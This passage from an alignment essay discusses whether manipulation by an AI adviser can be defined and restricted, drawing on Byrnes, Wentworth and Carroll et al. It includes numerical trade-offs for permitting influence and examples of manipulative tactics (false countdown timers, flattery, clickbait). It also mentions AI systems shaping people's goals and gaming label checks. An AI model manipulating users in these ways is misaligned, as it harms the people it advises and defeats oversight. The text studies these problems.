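Byrnes suspects that the search for a definition of manipulation fails because of how people think about it. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will rather than Ahmed's. This treats each person's will as uncaused, but everyone's wants are caused by their biology, upbringing and circumstances. An AI that understood people well would see such causes behind the saver's wish for security, and it would have no natural place to stop tracing them back.

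He compares this mistake to the illusion that the moon follows us as we walk. Someone with that illusion can still plan lunar missions, because she uses a different model at work. An AI might likewise keep the ordinary concept of manipulation but plan with an accurate model of people, in which the concept has no role. Its wish not to manipulate anyone would then have little effect on what it did.

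Several commenters thought they could define at least some manipulation without mentioning free will. They would count it as manipulation when one person tells another falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give her false beliefs, and she acts on those beliefs in a way that serves his preferences. This definition covers the lie about the button and most uses of selected evidence. It doesn't cover an adviser that changes what the saver wants without giving her any false belief, and such changes are Byrnes's main concern. He replied that his case rests less on free will than on his review of the existing proposals.

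So his argument generalizes from failed alternatives, and they fail for different reasons. The baseline of doing nothing, as he first understood it, gives wrong verdicts. He sets ideal reflection aside mainly because he doesn't know how to train such an abstract goal into the brain-like AI he studies. He offers no opinion on whether it would be easier to train into language models. A goal that is hard to train may still be well defined, so his review supports his conclusion less strongly than its length suggests. He calls the conclusion his current guess.

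The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave the most general reason to expect that a definition of manipulation exists. He supposes that a capable mind solves problems by dividing them into subproblems and handing these to further copies of its problem-solving module. A copy could often do better on its own subproblem by taking over other copies, but if copies did this all the time, the mind could not carry out any complicated plan. Capable minds must therefore have some principle that stops their parts from manipulating one another, and Wentworth guesses that different minds would arrive at much the same one.

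He describes his argument as frustratingly non-constructive, because it doesn't say what the principle is. Byrnes doubts that human minds have such separate parts. In his example, someone wants to wear a wet sweater that evening and is working out how to dry it. She doesn't consider using a hot dryer, which would shrink it, because her wish to look nice stays at the back of her mind. Wentworth answered that people often do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed but thought they later notice the failure and learn from it.

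Another commenter suggested that a module might lack the means to interfere. A part of the mind that plans a trip to the shop can choose "turn left at the light", but it has no action for making the whole mind want only to go to the shop. This resembles giving the adviser a few approved letters to choose from, and it would have the same drawback, since an adviser that has to explain unfamiliar things needs a rich set of actions.

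Even if Wentworth is right, it's unclear how much his principle would help the saver. The trip planner's goal is fixed by the larger plan it belongs to, so correcting its route is clearly different from replacing its goal. Nothing fixes the saver's goals like this, and she may be talking to the adviser partly to find out what she wants. Byrnes makes a similar point about an AI that learns to protect its own goals and then extends the same protection to people. If the AI wants only paperclips, it can avoid being manipulated by continuing to want paperclips, so it would learn little from its own case about people who are still deciding what they want.

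### Keeping the labels but trusting them less

A designer who finds none of these criteria ready for use could keep the channel rule and allow for mistakes in its labels. Suppose that permitting influence through a process gains 1 if the process is responsive and loses 10 if it isn't, and that forbidding it gains and loses nothing. If the designer thinks the "permitted" label is right with probability p, permitting the process is worth

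p × 1 − (1 − p) × 10,

which is above zero only if p is greater than 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A label with a 95 per cent chance of being right passes, with an expected value of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45.

But the AI looks for strong processes, and in the earlier selection example only about 70 per cent of those were labelled correctly. Permitting one is worth about 0.70 − 3.00 = −2.3, so the designer should forbid it. She therefore has to use the probability that a label is correct for a process the AI's search has selected.

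Reviewing the strongest processes would help, but in the same example about 90.5 per cent of them had correct labels after review, which is slightly below the threshold. The threshold rises with the stakes. If a wrong label caused a loss of only 2, the designer could permit a process at 67 per cent confidence, but if the loss were 100 she would need 99 per cent.

The calculation assumes the initial 95 per cent. That figure cannot be inferred from more records of customers' behaviour without normative assumptions, so it would have to come from something like the panel's verdicts. If the adviser updated the figure by asking customers whether their own responses were reasonable, the adviser would have an incentive to persuade them that they were.

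The designer could express her doubts by writing several partitions and letting the adviser send only messages that all of them allow. This can be as restrictive as the similar requirement that every version of a person must approve. If five partitions each independently allowed 80 per cent of messages, about 33 per cent would pass all five. With 20 partitions, about 1 per cent would pass. Real partitions would probably agree more often, so more messages would pass, including any that all the partitions wrongly allowed.

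The designer could instead limit the AI's search. If the adviser picked permitted processes at random, 95 per cent of its picks would be correctly labelled, and permitting them would be worthwhile again. But it would also persuade fewer people of true and useful things. The designer could let it pick by strength some of the time. With these numbers, and assuming that the stakes are the same for every message, it could do so for at most about one message in six before the average fell below the threshold.

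She could also penalise large effects, since changing a person's goals tends to have unusually large consequences. Byrnes objects that good advice has large consequences too.

Carroll and colleagues show that a shorter planning horizon removes some reasons to manipulate but can add others. An AI that looks only a few steps ahead cannot carry out slow forms of influence and has less time to benefit from faster ones. But it also ignores drawbacks that appear later. In their clickbait example, a system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it because disappointed users later value its recommendations less. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

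The bank's adviser would face the same trade-off. Suppose it loses one sale a month by complimenting customers for six months, and the trust this builds then brings two extra sales a month. It breaks even after nine months, so an adviser that plans only three months ahead has no reason to start. But suppose a countdown timer brings three extra sales tonight and loses five next year, when customers realise the deadline was false. An adviser that plans three months ahead will use the timer, while one that plans two years ahead will not.
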